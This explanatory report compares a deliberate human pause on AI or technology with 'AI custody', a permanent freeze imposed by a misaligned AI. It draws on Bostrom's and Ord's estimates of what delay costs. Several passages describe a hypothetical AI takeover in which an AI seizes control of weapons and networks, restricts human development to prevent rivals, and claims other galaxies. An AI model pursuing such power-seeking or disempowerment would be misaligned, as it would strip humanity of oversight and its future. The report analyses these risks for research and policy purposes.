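# A Temporary Technological Pause and a Permanent Freeze: Comparing What Each Would Cost the Future

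## Two ways technological development could stop

A technological freeze is a state in which a society stops developing new technology, by choice or under compulsion. Writers on artificial intelligence and the long-term future discuss two ways this could happen. People might deliberately stop for decades or even centuries because they think the next technology is too dangerous to build yet, and start again once they judge that they can build it safely. Or an AI system might take control of the world, keep people alive, and never let them develop anything further. Daily life in the fiftieth year of either freeze might be much the same. But the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2003 that even a very long delay can be worthwhile if it lowers the risk of losing the future altogether. By that argument, the second freeze is far worse because it would lose that future, while the first would only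 delay it.

### Potential and existential catastrophe

Humanity's potential is the total value of the best future still open to it. That future includes all the lives people could go on to live, on Earth and perhaps far beyond it, and whatever would make those lives good. An existential catastrophe is an event that permanently destroys this potential. The philosopher Toby Ord defined the term in much this way in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. His definition covers extinction, but also a world where people survive with no hope of recovery.

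Bostrom's 2002 essay on existential risks already covered such worlds. He called one class of outcomes "crunches", in which human life continues in some form but humanity can never become what it might have become. One of his examples, which doesn't involve AI, is a misguided world government that stops technological progress. The stop is a catastrophe because it is permanent, so a freeze that people choose for themselves can also become a catastrophe if they never manage to leave it.

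### A freeze that people choose

The proposals now under discussion concern AI, mostly its most powerful forms. The most far-reaching comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would forbid every signatory to build artificial superintelligence, which they define as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The treaty would have "unlimited duration", but Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes it as a very long delay rather than a permanent ban, noting that Yudkowsky and Soares seem to favour building superintelligence eventually and suggest creating a team of genetically engineered geniuses to help with the transition. In their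 annotations, they also say that treaties of unlimited duration need not last for ever, and that a more ambitious treaty could set out how AI development might later continue.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a companion text by MIRI's governance researchers, is more explicit about when the halt would end. The halt would last until AI development can proceed without catastrophic risk. The United States and China would begin it, and other countries would join. Under the limits in MIRI's *Summary* (2026), nobody could train a model with more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, less than a tenth of what GPT-4 took, though people would keep the safe AI applications they already have.

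The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit known for its forecasting scenarios, wants a shorter delay. In July 2026 it published *AI 2040*, a scenario it recommends rather than predicts, in which the American and Chinese governments put off superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, told Axios that the transition should take "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year. This delay would not freeze technology in general. Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the project, told Semafor, "We're not exactly de-growthers", and a footnote to the scenario has the world economy growing roughly 200-fold during the 2030s.

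In September Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, asked for even less. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the danger if developers spent it on alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend. He added that pacing does not mean halting. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he called a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build the technology first and that its benefits are very large.

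Some of his critics want much more. Lifland (2026), speaking for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, calls for a pause in AI research as soon as possible, followed by an international deal and many years of slowdown. The group estimates that Anthropic's experimental 14-day waiting period, if kept up throughout, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, argues that reaching superintelligence more slowly does nothing about the threat it poses, and asks governments to ban it worldwide.

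Governments have been less receptive to a slowdown than the leaders of AI companies. According to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind backed Amodei's September essay, while Donald Trump refused a slowdown and Beijing dismissed the idea as a "Cold War playbook".

All of these proposals fall short of a complete technological freeze, which would stop medicine, energy and everything else along with AI. A ban on superintelligence might slow those fields too, perhaps a good deal, if AI would otherwise have done most of the research. The complete freeze is the more demanding case to compare with permanent loss, because a pause of the same length that affects only AI should lose no more of humanity's potential.

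### A freeze that an AI imposes

An AI system whose aims differ from those of its builders could come to control the world's weapons, factories and networks. It might then kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that outcome, and in Bostrom's 2026 models a failed launch of superintelligence kills everyone. But the system might also spare people. They need at most one planet, so an AI with the resources of many stars would lose very little by leaving them alive, and even a faint concern for them might be enough. Letting them keep inventing would be riskier for the AI, because people who are free to develop technology could build a second superintelligence to oppose it. A takeover that spares people would therefore plausibly come with tight limits on what they may build.

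In this report, "AI custody" means that an AI keeps humans alive but controls what they may do and develop. The people in custody might number eight billion or a few thousand, they might be comfortable or wretched, and they might or might not know who is in charge.

Researchers have written more about how humanity could lose power than about life afterwards. Joe Carlsmith's 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* sets out a step-by-step argument that AI could permanently disempower humanity, with or without causing extinction. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes a quieter route in which no AI seizes power. AI systems gradually replace people in the economy, culture and government until those institutions no longer depend on humans or respond to them, and people cannot win their influence back. This is not quite custody, because there is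 no single warden and no deliberate ban on human technology.

The worry also comes up in everyday arguments about AI companies. In the November 2026 newsletter *AI #196*, thezvi reported a dispute over "Handoverism", about whether anyone could build superintelligence without handing power to it and, if not, whether people should refrain from building it. But nobody has written a plan for custody as detailed as the fifteen articles and annotations that exist for a pause. Any estimate of what the future would lose under custody therefore has to assume the details, and depends heavily on them.

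### Where the two cases differ

The plainest difference is who can end the freeze. A freeze is revisable if the people living under it can end it in practice, not only on paper. Under Yudkowsky and Soares's draft treaty, for example, any country may withdraw on 12 months' notice, but during that year it must give up its large clusters of AI chips or permanently disable them. Afterwards it still faces sanctions, sabotage or military strikes if it tries to build superintelligence, so withdrawing from the treaty does not free a country from the freeze. The parties can change the treaty's purpose only by amending it, and a single objection blocks an amendment.

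Yet the people behind each of these obstacles can change their minds, and the parties meet every three years to review the treaty. Agreements of unlimited duration do end. One example in the annotations is the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which the United States left in 2019. Under AI custody, people have no such review. They can resume development only if the AI lets them or breaks down, and they can't make either happen.

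How long a freeze lasts is a separate question from whether it can be revised, though the two tend to go together. A revisable freeze could last a thousand years because nobody wants to end it, and custody could end after thirty if the AI failed or its aims changed. As far as the people inside can tell, custody has no end, but they could be wrong. People can also be wrong about a pause. The governments that start one may intend to lift it, but their successors may be unable or unwilling to.

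During a human pause nobody settles the rest of the universe, and most of what people could have reached at the start is still within reach when they resume. An AI that holds humanity in custody can still invent new technology, send probes to other stars and claim what it finds there, so people released later might find the galaxies already taken. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists the allocation of resources beyond Earth among the questions that societies will have to decide quickly once AI speeds up technological change. In a takeover, the AI would decide it for them. However, an AI that guards Earth and ignores the stars would also fit the definition.

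Waiting also has dangers. Bostrom points out that a world without superintelligence still runs some risk of destroying itself, and he expects that risk to grow as other powerful technologies arrive. A complete freeze would prevent those technologies, but it would also leave existing nuclear arsenals in place and stop work on better vaccines. Enforcement is also dangerous because the draft treaty permits strikes on AI facilities as a last resort, even in countries that never signed.

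Some of this reverses under custody. An AI that wants no rivals has reason to prevent wars and confiscate the most dangerous weapons, so people might well face fewer disasters of their own making. But their survival would depend on one system whose aims they did not choose and cannot change.

Daily life could be better under either a pause or a permanent freeze. If a pause covers all technology, medicine stays where it is, and Bostrom estimates that 170,000 people a day now die from disease, ageing and other causes. Under a permanent freeze, a custodian could hand out cures that no human laboratory had found. Some people would gladly accept that, at least for themselves, even though they would lose any say in how things go and any prospect that their descendants might have one. How serious that loss is depends partly on ethical views about who counts and what makes a life good.

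People who propose a pause intend to learn from it. Amodei thinks the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because researchers could learn little about the danger from the weak models of that time, but he calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". Bostrom's models similarly assume that safety research goes fastest just after AI reaches human-level general ability, when researchers can study such systems directly. If they are right, a century-long halt that begins too early, or that forbids the study of advanced systems, would advance AI safety research less than its length suggests. It would still leave time for other work, such as building institutions and debating what sort of future people want.

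People in custody could think about all this too, and they might learn a good deal about AI by living under its control, but they could not act on their conclusions. Bostrom makes the same point on a smaller scale about safety tests, whose value depends on whether the people in charge are willing and able to change their decisions in response to the results.

The usual comparison between a pause and custody changes all six of these things at once, which makes it hard to see how much of the difference in lost value comes from the power to resume alone. That power would not bring back galaxies an AI had already claimed, and humanity could lose its future without any AI taking it if a voluntary pause became impossible to lift. Isolating the effect of the power to resume requires less familiar cases, such as a custodian that leaves the stars alone or a pause that everyone entered freely and nobody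 can end.

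## What a delay costs

Suppose people stop developing technology for a hundred years, then resume, and nothing goes wrong in between. Everything they would have built still comes a century late, and so do the people who would have lived because of it. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) tries to estimate how many lives would be lost to such a delay.

### Bostrom's count

Stars burn whether or not anyone uses their light, and a sufficiently advanced civilisation could use it to keep people alive. Bostrom therefore treats unused starlight as a loss. He estimates that the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes our own, contains 10^13 (ten trillion) stars. If an average star could support 10^10 people, slightly more than live on Earth now, the supercluster could hold 10^23 people at any one time. If each of them lived for about a century, or roughly three billion seconds,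 every second of delay would forfeit more than 10^13 potential lives.

Bostrom's cautious estimate assumes that everyone has a biological body. His larger one assumes that computers could run human minds. He uses an estimate that a star with a planet-sized computer around it could power 10^42 operations a second, and assumes that a human brain needs 10^17. Each star could then run 10^25 minds and the whole supercluster 10^38, so a century of delay would mean 10^38 fewer lives. He also mentions a published estimate of 10^46 lives a century, based on the rate at which entropy increases. He doesn't use it as a lower bound because it assumes that people could put all the lost entropy to work, and no known technology comes close to that.

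The estimates differ by many orders of magnitude, but Bostrom says the exact numbers don't matter so long as they are huge. They matter even less for comparing a temporary pause with a permanent freeze. The value of a settled supercluster per century is a factor in both the loss from arriving late and the loss from never arriving, so it cancels when one loss is divided by the other.

The conclusion depends more on the ethical assumptions. The future lives must be worth living, their value must add up (nobody's welfare counts for less because many others are also happy), and a life must not count for less because it comes later. Bostrom thinks the conclusion would still hold if these conditions were loosened somewhat. For instance, someone who values diversity, which probably doesn't double when the population does, could still agree with him as long as a significant part of what they value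 does add up.

### Why safety still comes first

Bostrom concludes that cutting existential risk by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. On its own, his count of lives would favor haste, since bringing settlement forward by one second would be worth ten trillion lives, more than any charity can offer. But galaxies last for billions of years, while the delays that anyone could realistically cause or prevent last years or decades, so such a delay would lose far less than never settling at all.

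Bostrom doesn't show the division, but it can be reconstructed. If a settled supercluster would last a billion years with a steady population, then 1% of its value is 10 million years' worth. A billion years is 10^7 centuries, which at 10^23 lives each makes 10^30 lives. A one-century delay would lose 10^23 of them, or 1 in 10 million. The share is smaller for galaxies that last longer than a billion years, which is presumably why he wrote "over".

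Nick Bostrom argues in "Astronomical Waste" that reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four" for anyone who wants the largest total of worthwhile lives. His answer is less clear-cut for people who count only those already alive. By his arithmetic, a ten-year pause is worthwhile for those who want the largest total if it raises humanity's chance of a long future by more than 1 part in 100 million.

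A pause needs to reduce the risk of catastrophe only very slightly to be worthwhile, but it does have to reduce it. One that raised the risk by even 1 part in a million would do more harm than good, however short it was. Bostrom shows that a pause's effect on risk matters far more than the delay itself, but not whether any given pause lowers the risk.

### Galaxies slipping out of reach

Bostrom's loss is one of time, since people would use the same stars for fewer years. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Ord (2021) calculates a loss of territory. Because the expansion of space is accelerating, a light signal sent from Earth today can only ever reach galaxies that are now within 16.5 billion light-years, a region containing about 20 billion galaxies. Nothing travels faster than light, so people could never visit or affect anything beyond that limit.

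The limit of what we can reach is about 16.5 billion light-years away and moves inwards by about one light-year every year. When a sphere's radius shrinks by a tiny fraction, its volume shrinks by three times that fraction, so the yearly loss is three parts in 16.5 billion, or 1 in 5.5 billion. Ord rounds this to about one part in 5 billion a year, or three galaxies. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) says that the thought of whole galaxies receding each year could push humanity towards a "grand strategy of haste", but replies that only the relative loss matters.

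That relative loss is the delay loss, e, the share of humanity's potential lost for each year that expansion into space is put off. Its value is 0.0000000002. If a freeze postpones the first launches by exactly as long as it lasts, the total loss is e times the length of the freeze. A ten-year freeze would lose 1 part in 500 million of the potential, a hundred-year freeze 1 part in 50 million, and a thousand-year freeze 1 part in 5 million. These losses are equivalent to about 30, 300 and 3,000 galaxies.

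The shortest delay in Ord's table, a million years, is longer than human history and loses about 0.02% of the galaxies we could reach. A delay of 10 million years loses about 0.2%, 100 million years 2%, a billion years 20% and ten billion years 80%. After 150 billion years, people could no longer leave the Local Group, the 55 galaxies that gravity holds together with ours. Slower spacecraft reach far fewer galaxies, but the percentages lost are nearly the same at any speed between 2% and 100% of the speed of light.

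By Ord's estimate, a one-year delay is therefore worthwhile if it brings an improvement of 1 part in 5 billion in the speed of the ships, the chance of surviving until launch, or the quality of what people go on to do in each galaxy. A delay of a century requires an improvement of 1 part in 50 million. A successful pause made for any serious reason would probably bring a larger improvement than that.

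The loss from a century's delay is a fifth as large in Ord's estimate as in the reconstruction of Bostrom's figure, because the two treat resources differently. If value depends on using a star's light as it shines, a century of unused light is lost for good. But less than 0.1% of a star's mass ever becomes starlight. Ord suggests that other methods, such as dropping matter into black holes, could release far more energy, in which case the light wasted before anyone arrives would be insignificant. He also discusses a civilisation that gathers resources early and then waits a trillion years or more to use them, because computing takes less energy in a colder universe. A late start would make little difference to such a civilisation, apart from the galaxies it could no longer reach.

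Both calculations leave out competition from other civilisations. Bostrom chose a single supercluster partly because people can be less sure of reaching a larger region before anyone else. If others are also expanding, a delay would let them take territory that humans could have settled. Suppose, for illustration, that rivals moving at nearly the speed of light would meet human settlers a billion light-years out in every direction. Each year of delay would bring that frontier about half a light-year closer, so a century's delay would shrink the volume humans could settle by roughly 1 part in 7 million. That is several times Ord's figure but still very small.

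### If dark energy is weakening

Ord assumes the standard model of cosmology, in which dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion, keeps the same density as space grows. Cosmologists are less sure of this than they were in 2021. In March 2025, the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) survey, which is mapping almost 50 million galaxies, released an analysis of its first three years of data. The analysis suggested that dark energy is getting weaker.

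The strength of the evidence that dark energy is changing depends on which data researchers combine with DESI's. According to *Probing dynamical dark energy with late-time data* (2026), DESI's distances together with the Planck satellite's measurements of the early universe favour changing dark energy at 3.1 sigma. If dark energy were constant, chance would produce a discrepancy that large about once in 500 tries. Adding data on exploding stars gives 2.8 to 4.2 sigma, depending on the catalogue. More recent analyses find somewhat weaker evidence. *Cosmological constraints from the DESI DR1 Bispectrum Full-Shape and DR2 BAO* (2026) finds no significant preference for change in DESI's data alone, and 2.8 sigma with the early-universe measurements. *Constraints on Dynamical Dark Energy from Multiple Probes* (2026) combines DESI's data with data from the separate Dark Energy Survey and finds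 a discrepancy of 3.0 sigma.

Physicists usually want 5 sigma before they claim a discovery. Experts also disagree about the DESI results. *Dark energy could be fading* (Schilling, 2026) quotes the astrophysicist Catherine Heymans as "very convinced" and the cosmologist George Efstathiou as confident that the DESI team has misread its data. According to Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026), the Dark Energy Survey's final results do not quite fit the leading theory. DESI's next large set of results should come in 2027, according to *Probing departures from ΛCDM by late-time datasets* (2025).

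We can test the estimated loss from delay without first settling whether dark energy is constant. Cosmologists describe dark energy by w, its pressure divided by its energy density, which is −1 if dark energy is constant. Ord notes that for any value between −1 and −1/3, the expansion would keep accelerating and his results would stay roughly the same. *Constraints on Dynamical Dark Energy from Multiple Probes* gives a combined estimate for w of about −0.82 today, which is within that range but rising. If w later rose above −1/3 and stayed there, the limit on reachable galaxies would disappear.

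*Relaxation Dark Energy* (2026) describes such a case, in which the acceleration ends between 27 and 92 billion years from now, the universe keeps expanding ever more slowly, and no galaxy becomes permanently unreachable. The range is wide because it comes from extrapolating a recent trend far into the future. In such a universe Ord's reason for hurrying would disappear, though he thinks a civilisation's resources might still be finite, since matter decays and other civilisations would eventually be in the way.

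The bad cases are a "Big Rip", in which w stays below −1 and the expansion tears everything apart, and the collapse that Schilling calls a remote possibility. In either case, the universe would end at a finite time. The geometry behind Ord's figure still gives a rough guide, because the fraction lost each year is about three divided by the distance, in light-years, that light can still cover. If such an end halved that distance, a century's delay would lose about 1 part in 25 million instead of 1 in 50 million. The distance would have to fall to about 300 million light-years for that loss to reach even one part in a million, and nothing in the DESI results points to an end that close. The current dispute might change e by a factor of a few, most likely downwards.

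### The future as an area

Counting galaxies assumes that people will go to them. Ord's *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* offers a more general method that also works for a future on Earth. It plots the value humanity achieves per year against time, and the value of the whole future is the area under the curve from now until humanity's end. This suits any ethical view on which value occurs at particular times and adds up across them. It doesn't suit a view that judges history by the average wellbeing of everyone who ever lives, because one year's contribution to that average depends on all the other years. Ord also counts a year's value the same whenever it comes.

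On this graph, a temporary pause adds a flat stretch at today's height, and then the old curve resumes where it left off. How much is lost depends on what happens at the far end of the curve.

Suppose first that something outside human control fixes the end date, such as the sun making Earth uninhabitable. Let the present be worth 1 unit a year and the final centuries 100 units a year. A hundred-year freeze adds a hundred years at 1 unit and pushes a hundred years at 100 units past the deadline, where nobody will live them. The loss is 100 × (100 − 1), or 9,900 units. In general,

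cost of delay ≈ length of delay × (final yearly value − present yearly value).

Ord derives the formula for bringing progress forward, and a delay reverses its sign. The formula does not depend on the length of the future, so a century's delay loses 9,900 units whether the future lasts a million years or a billion. The loss is a smaller share of the total in the longer future, because the total area grows with every extra year.

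Now suppose progress itself causes the end, for example because people at a certain stage of development will invent something that kills them. A hundred-year freeze then delays the end by a hundred years. The future loses no later years and gains a hundred worth 1 unit each, or 100 units in total. On this assumption, a freeze makes the future worse only if life today is worse than nothing. By the same reasoning, speeding up progress just skips part of history.

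Nobody knows which assumption is right, and the truth could well be a mixture. If the two assumptions are equally likely, the expected loss in the example is 4,900 units, the average of a loss of 9,900 and a gain of 100.

The formula also assumes that the delay is never made up. A society that spent its pause planning might develop faster afterwards and catch up with where it would have been. Ord's version for temporary changes replaces the final yearly value with the yearly value when the effect ends. If people caught up when a year was worth 10 units, the century's delay would have lost 900 units instead of 9,900. A delay loses a larger share of the total if yearly value never stops growing. People who settled space at a steady speed would gain resources roughly as the cube of the time elapsed, so the last year would be worth about four times the average one. A delay would then lose about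 four times the share that it would if yearly value had levelled off.

### Shorter futures

Bostrom and Ord both find that a delay loses only a tiny share of the future's value because they assume an enormous future. If people never leave Earth, or die out sooner, a century's delay loses a larger share. The share is easiest to calculate if we assume that the end date is fixed, that value soon rises to a plateau, and that a year on the plateau is worth far more than a year now. The share lost is then the delay divided by the length of the future.

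| Future | 10-year delay | 100-year delay | 1,000-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachable universe, at Ord's rate | 1 in 500 million | 1 in 50 million | 1 in 5 million |
| A billion years on Earth | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 in a million |
| A million years | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10,000 years | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

Ord estimates that Earth will remain habitable for roughly a billion years and that a typical species lasts about a million. Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2019) uses a more conservative 500 million years for Earth, which would double the losses in the second row. Every figure in the lower three rows would halve if life on the plateau were only twice as good as life today, and would fall to zero if it were no better.

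Even in the bottom row, a century's pause can be worthwhile. Suppose that building superintelligence now carries a 10% risk of extinction and that a century of work would cut this to 5%. The chance of survival would rise from 90% to 95%, making the expected future about 5.6% more valuable, while the delay would reduce its value by 1%. A thousand-year pause with the same benefit would not be worthwhile, though it easily would be if the future lasted a million years. The length of a pause therefore matters when the future is short, but hardly matters in Bostrom's argument.

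### Thorstad's objection

The philosopher David Thorstad argues that many people who worry about existential risk are committed to a gloomier outlook than a future of 10,000 years, which may already look too gloomy to plan around. They tend to think that the risk is high this century, and unless it falls sharply afterwards, humanity will die out within a few centuries.

In the simplest version of Thorstad's argument, every century is equally valuable and carries the same risk of catastrophe. If that risk is 20%, humanity has an 80% chance of surviving one century, a 64% chance of surviving two, and about a 51% chance of surviving three. Multiplying each century's value by the chance of surviving it and adding up the results gives an expected future worth four centuries like this one. Removing all risk for the coming century would raise that total to five. Thorstad finds that the gain is always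 one century, whatever the level of risk. Removing a higher risk improves the chance of surviving the century by more, but the future after it is worth less.

Bostrom's percentage point is a reduction in the total chance that humanity ever loses its future, but efforts made this century can directly reduce only this century's risk. To have even a 1% chance of lasting a billion years, humanity would have to keep its average risk to about 1 in 2 million per century.

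Thorstad's point about the value of reducing risk also bears on the cost of delay. Suppose the 20% risk per century continues unchanged through a freeze, and life after the freeze is much better than life during it. People then have an 80% chance of surviving a century-long freeze, so the freeze reduces the expected value of the future by 20%. This holds whatever shape the curve takes afterwards, because people must survive the same extra century to reach any of it. A one-off improvement in the chance of survival from 80% to 81% would then justify a delay of less than six years, whereas Bostrom would have accepted a delay of ten million years.

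The usual reply is that the present is a uniquely dangerous "time of perils", after which the risk will fall to almost nothing. People might become wiser or settle other planets. Ord points out that a civilisation with independent settlements across many planets and galaxies would be much harder to destroy, because it could outlive any one of them. Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall steeply enough or stay low for long enough, and space settlement would probably come too late to help with this century's dangers. Ord grants that a war or an ideology could spread between settlements while they can still reach one another.

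If the reply succeeds, the future is vast again, but a freeze would still put it at risk by keeping people in the dangerous period for longer. How much harm a delay would do depends on where the present risk comes from.

A complete freeze would suspend the risks from technologies still to be invented, so the end date set by those risks would move back by the length of the freeze. Natural risks, such as asteroids and volcanoes, would continue, but they are probably small. Ord notes that our species has survived for about 300,000 years, or 3,000 centuries. If natural risk had been as high as 1 in 1,000 per century, humanity would have had only about a 5% chance of lasting that long. A century of waiting with natural risk alone should therefore reduce the expected future by less than 0.1%. Existing nuclear weapons would add to that loss, and the dangers of biotechnology would keep growing during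 a pause confined to AI.

Another reply is that the risk itself is uncertain. Suppose there is a 90% chance that Thorstad's gloomy picture is correct, with a 20% risk in every century forever, and a 10% chance that humanity will last a billion years. The first possibility gives an average future of about 450 years, while the second adds 100 million years to the expected total. A century's delay loses at most about a hundred good years in either case, or roughly 1 in a million of that total.

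The weakness of this reply is that it works even when the hopeful possibility is extremely unlikely. If the billion-year future has a one-in-a-million chance, it still supplies more than two-thirds of the expected total, and a century's delay reduces that total by about 6%. Tarsney finds the same pattern in his own models. The case for prioritising the far future looks robust for people who simply maximise expected value, but on some plausible views of the world it depends on minuscule probabilities of astronomical payoffs. Someone who refuses to bet on such probabilities, and who also thinks the present danger would continue through a freeze, has to treat a century of delay as a serious loss.

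## What a permanent freeze loses

After a hundred-year pause, people can resume developing technology a century late, whereas a permanent freeze rules out any further development. Philosophers who work on existential risk could call such a freeze a catastrophe even if everyone under it, and all their descendants until the sun makes Earth uninhabitable, lived comfortably to old age.

### A catastrophe that nobody dies in

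Permanently losing humanity's potential would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died. Bostrom's 2013 paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* names permanent stagnation as one class of existential catastrophe. In this class, humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, which is roughly the most control over nature that anyone could feasibly achieve. A civilisation might stagnate because it collapses and never recovers, or because it levels off permanently. A permanent technological freeze is a case of levelling off, whether a government or an AI imposes it.

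AI custody is harder to classify, because in that paper Bostrom uses "humanity" for all intelligent life that originates on Earth. If the AI only guards Earth, everyone stagnates. But an AI that originated on Earth counts as humanity in this sense, so if it went on to invent everything there is to invent, humanity would have reached technological maturity. Bostrom has a separate class, flawed realisation, for futures that reach maturity but achieve little of value. Custody under an expanding AI belongs there if the AI's civilisation is worth little. If that civilisation is worth a great deal, custody may not be an existential catastrophe by his definition.

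Ord counts as a catastrophe an "unrecoverable dystopia", in which civilisation carries on in a terrible form with little or no value. Comfortable custody might not be terrible to live in, so if it counts, it is because it has so little value compared with what people could otherwise have had. Ord deliberately leaves open how the set of possible futures determines humanity's potential, so his definition doesn't settle how good a permanent freeze would have to be to avoid being a catastrophe.

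In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves suggests that, on the best understanding of "potential", a loss of potential is in theory the same as a loss of expected value, though she doesn't claim her argument is conclusive. Expected value is the average value of all possible futures, weighted by how likely each one is. On this view, the loss from a permanent freeze is the amount by which it lowers that average.

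Some writers object to measuring catastrophes by lost value. *Democratising Risk* argues that doing so ties the whole subject to one group's idea of what is valuable. *Existential risk is badly named*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, separates extinction, which nearly every ethical view gives us reason to prevent, from stagnation, and treats the priority of preventing stagnation as a separate question. That seems right, because extinction kills everyone and people don't need a theory of the far future to object to it. A comfortable permanent freeze is bad mostly because of what it prevents, and people disagree a lot about how bad that is.

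### What one star keeps

By Bostrom's figures, a supercluster has 10^13 stars, and 10^10 people could live around each. If humanity stayed around the sun, its population would be 1 part in 10^13 of what the supercluster could support. Bostrom doesn't make this comparison, but it follows from his figures.

The fraction assumes that people under a freeze would last as long as free people and use a star equally well, and neither seems likely. Ord thinks that people who moved to younger or longer-lived stars could last at least a thousand times as long as Earth stays habitable. If the AI leaves everyone on Earth until the sun makes it uninhabitable, the fraction falls to 1 in 10^16. If free people would have run minds on computers while people under the freeze stayed biological, it falls to 1 in 10^28, since Bostrom's larger estimate for the supercluster is 10^38 minds. A generous AI could run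 minds on the sun's energy too, which would bring the fraction back up to 1 in 10^13, the highest it can be while humanity has only one star out of 10^13.

These differences hardly matter to someone who values the future by adding up lives, because the loss is nearly total in every case. It is about 50 million times the loss from a century's delay at Ord's rate.

Ord distinguishes two reasons why the future might be worth more than the present century. It could last much longer, and each century of it could be much better. He thinks either factor could be a billion or more, and they multiply. A permanent freeze need not shorten the future. People in an AI's custody might even outlast free people if the AI prevented their wars. But the freeze removes the chance of better centuries, so the loss depends on how much better they would have been. A larger civilisation is one way they could be better,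 and Ord is undecided about how much size counts: "this may matter a great deal. Or it may not."

### If extra people add less and less

Ord's method of adding up value over time works for views other than the total view, on which twice as many equally happy people are twice as good. It works if each extra person adds less value the more people there already are, or if a year's value is the average wellbeing of the people alive in it.

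Suppose 10^10 people live in custody for as long as 10^23 free people would have lived across the supercluster. The table gives the share of the free future's value that remains on several illustrative views.

| How a year's value grows with population | Share kept if lives are equally good | Share kept if free lives would be ten times better |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to it | 1 in 10^13 | 1 in 10^14 |
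| With its square root | 1 in 3 million | 1 in 30 million |
| With its tenth root | 5% | 0.5% |
| With its logarithm | 43% | 4% |
| Not at all | 100% | 10% |

Even if value grows only with the square root of population, so that a hundred times as many people count for ten times as much, a permanent freeze still loses almost all of the future's value. Humanity would keep a sizeable share only if population size hardly mattered and lives without the freeze would not have been much better.

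Bostrom notes that more money does little for people whose basic needs are met, and that Bill Gates doesn't seem dramatically happier than many people of modest means. But he thinks future technology might change this by turning resources into greater mental powers and much longer lives, whose value might not tail off. An AI could give some of these benefits to people in custody. According to *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, a superintelligence that chose to keep humanity going would have no reason to do it badly, and humans could live as well as their share of resources allowed. But nobody limited to that share could ever grow to match the strongest superintelligences, because a given amount of matter can do only so much computing. And in the very distant future, as the universe's resources run out, a small share would force humanity to shrink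 or stop.

Bostrom expects his conclusion to hold even if only part of what we value keeps adding up, but whether it does depends on how people combine views they are unsure about. Someone might give equal weight to the total view and the logarithmic one. If they set the value of the best future to 1 on each view, frozen humanity keeps about 22% of that value. If they instead set the value of a year of life in custody to 1 on each view, a year of the free future is worth 10^13 on the total view and 2.3 on the logarithmic one, so the total view almost entirely determines the result. Philosophers have no agreed way to choose between these scales.

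On the views in the table, a pause loses far less than a permanent freeze. If yearly value soon levels off and frozen people last as long as free ones, a pause loses the difference between the final and present yearly value for as long as it lasts, and a permanent freeze loses that difference for the whole remaining future. With a billion years left, a permanent freeze loses 10 million times as much as a century's pause, whether free life would have been a trillion times better than frozen life or 1% better. The only exception is the view that free life would have been no better, in which case neither a pause nor a permanent freeze loses anything.

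These percentages don't cover every objection to custody. Ord says his method measures only value and doesn't account for personal freedoms or unbreakable rules. Someone who thinks it wrong to hold people captive, however contented they are, would object to custody even in the case shown in the bottom row of the table.

### If the AI's civilisation is worth something

Matthew Barnett argues in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* that people who apply Bostrom's reasoning to AI overlook the fact that an AI would presumably use the galaxies it took. An asteroid that killed everyone would, as far as we know, leave the universe without advanced life, whereas an AI takeover would leave it to another civilisation. Utilitarians who want as much satisfaction as possible, whoever has it, should therefore ask whether the AIs would produce less of it than we would. Barnett finds only weak reasons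 to think they would.

One possible reason is that the AIs might not be conscious. But octopuses are probably conscious, he says, and their last common ancestor with humans was a primitive flatworm that lived over 530 million years ago. So consciousness seems to have evolved more than once. Most theories attribute it to kinds of information processing that advanced AIs would probably share with animals.

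Another objection is that AIs might not care about creating conscious beings. Barnett replies that most humans don't either. Few people are total utilitarians, and apart from their own children, most of the conscious beings people deliberately create are animals raised for food. He expects AIs that learn from human writing to pick up something like our moral concepts, and thinks they could turn out more utilitarian than we are. Even an AI with an arbitrary goal, such as making paperclips, might enjoy achieving it, and he doesn't see why satisfying a person's desire for a luxury watch would be worth much more.

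Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, is less hopeful. In a passage that Barnett quotes, he says that people who trust AIs to make something good of the universe are thinking of them as our children, and that it would be just as accurate to compare them to corporations and imagine "automated PepsiCo spreading throughout the universe". He doesn't rule out every AI successor, though. *Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI* describes a thought experiment in his post about using simulated civilisations to find out which ones might deserve to succeed us.

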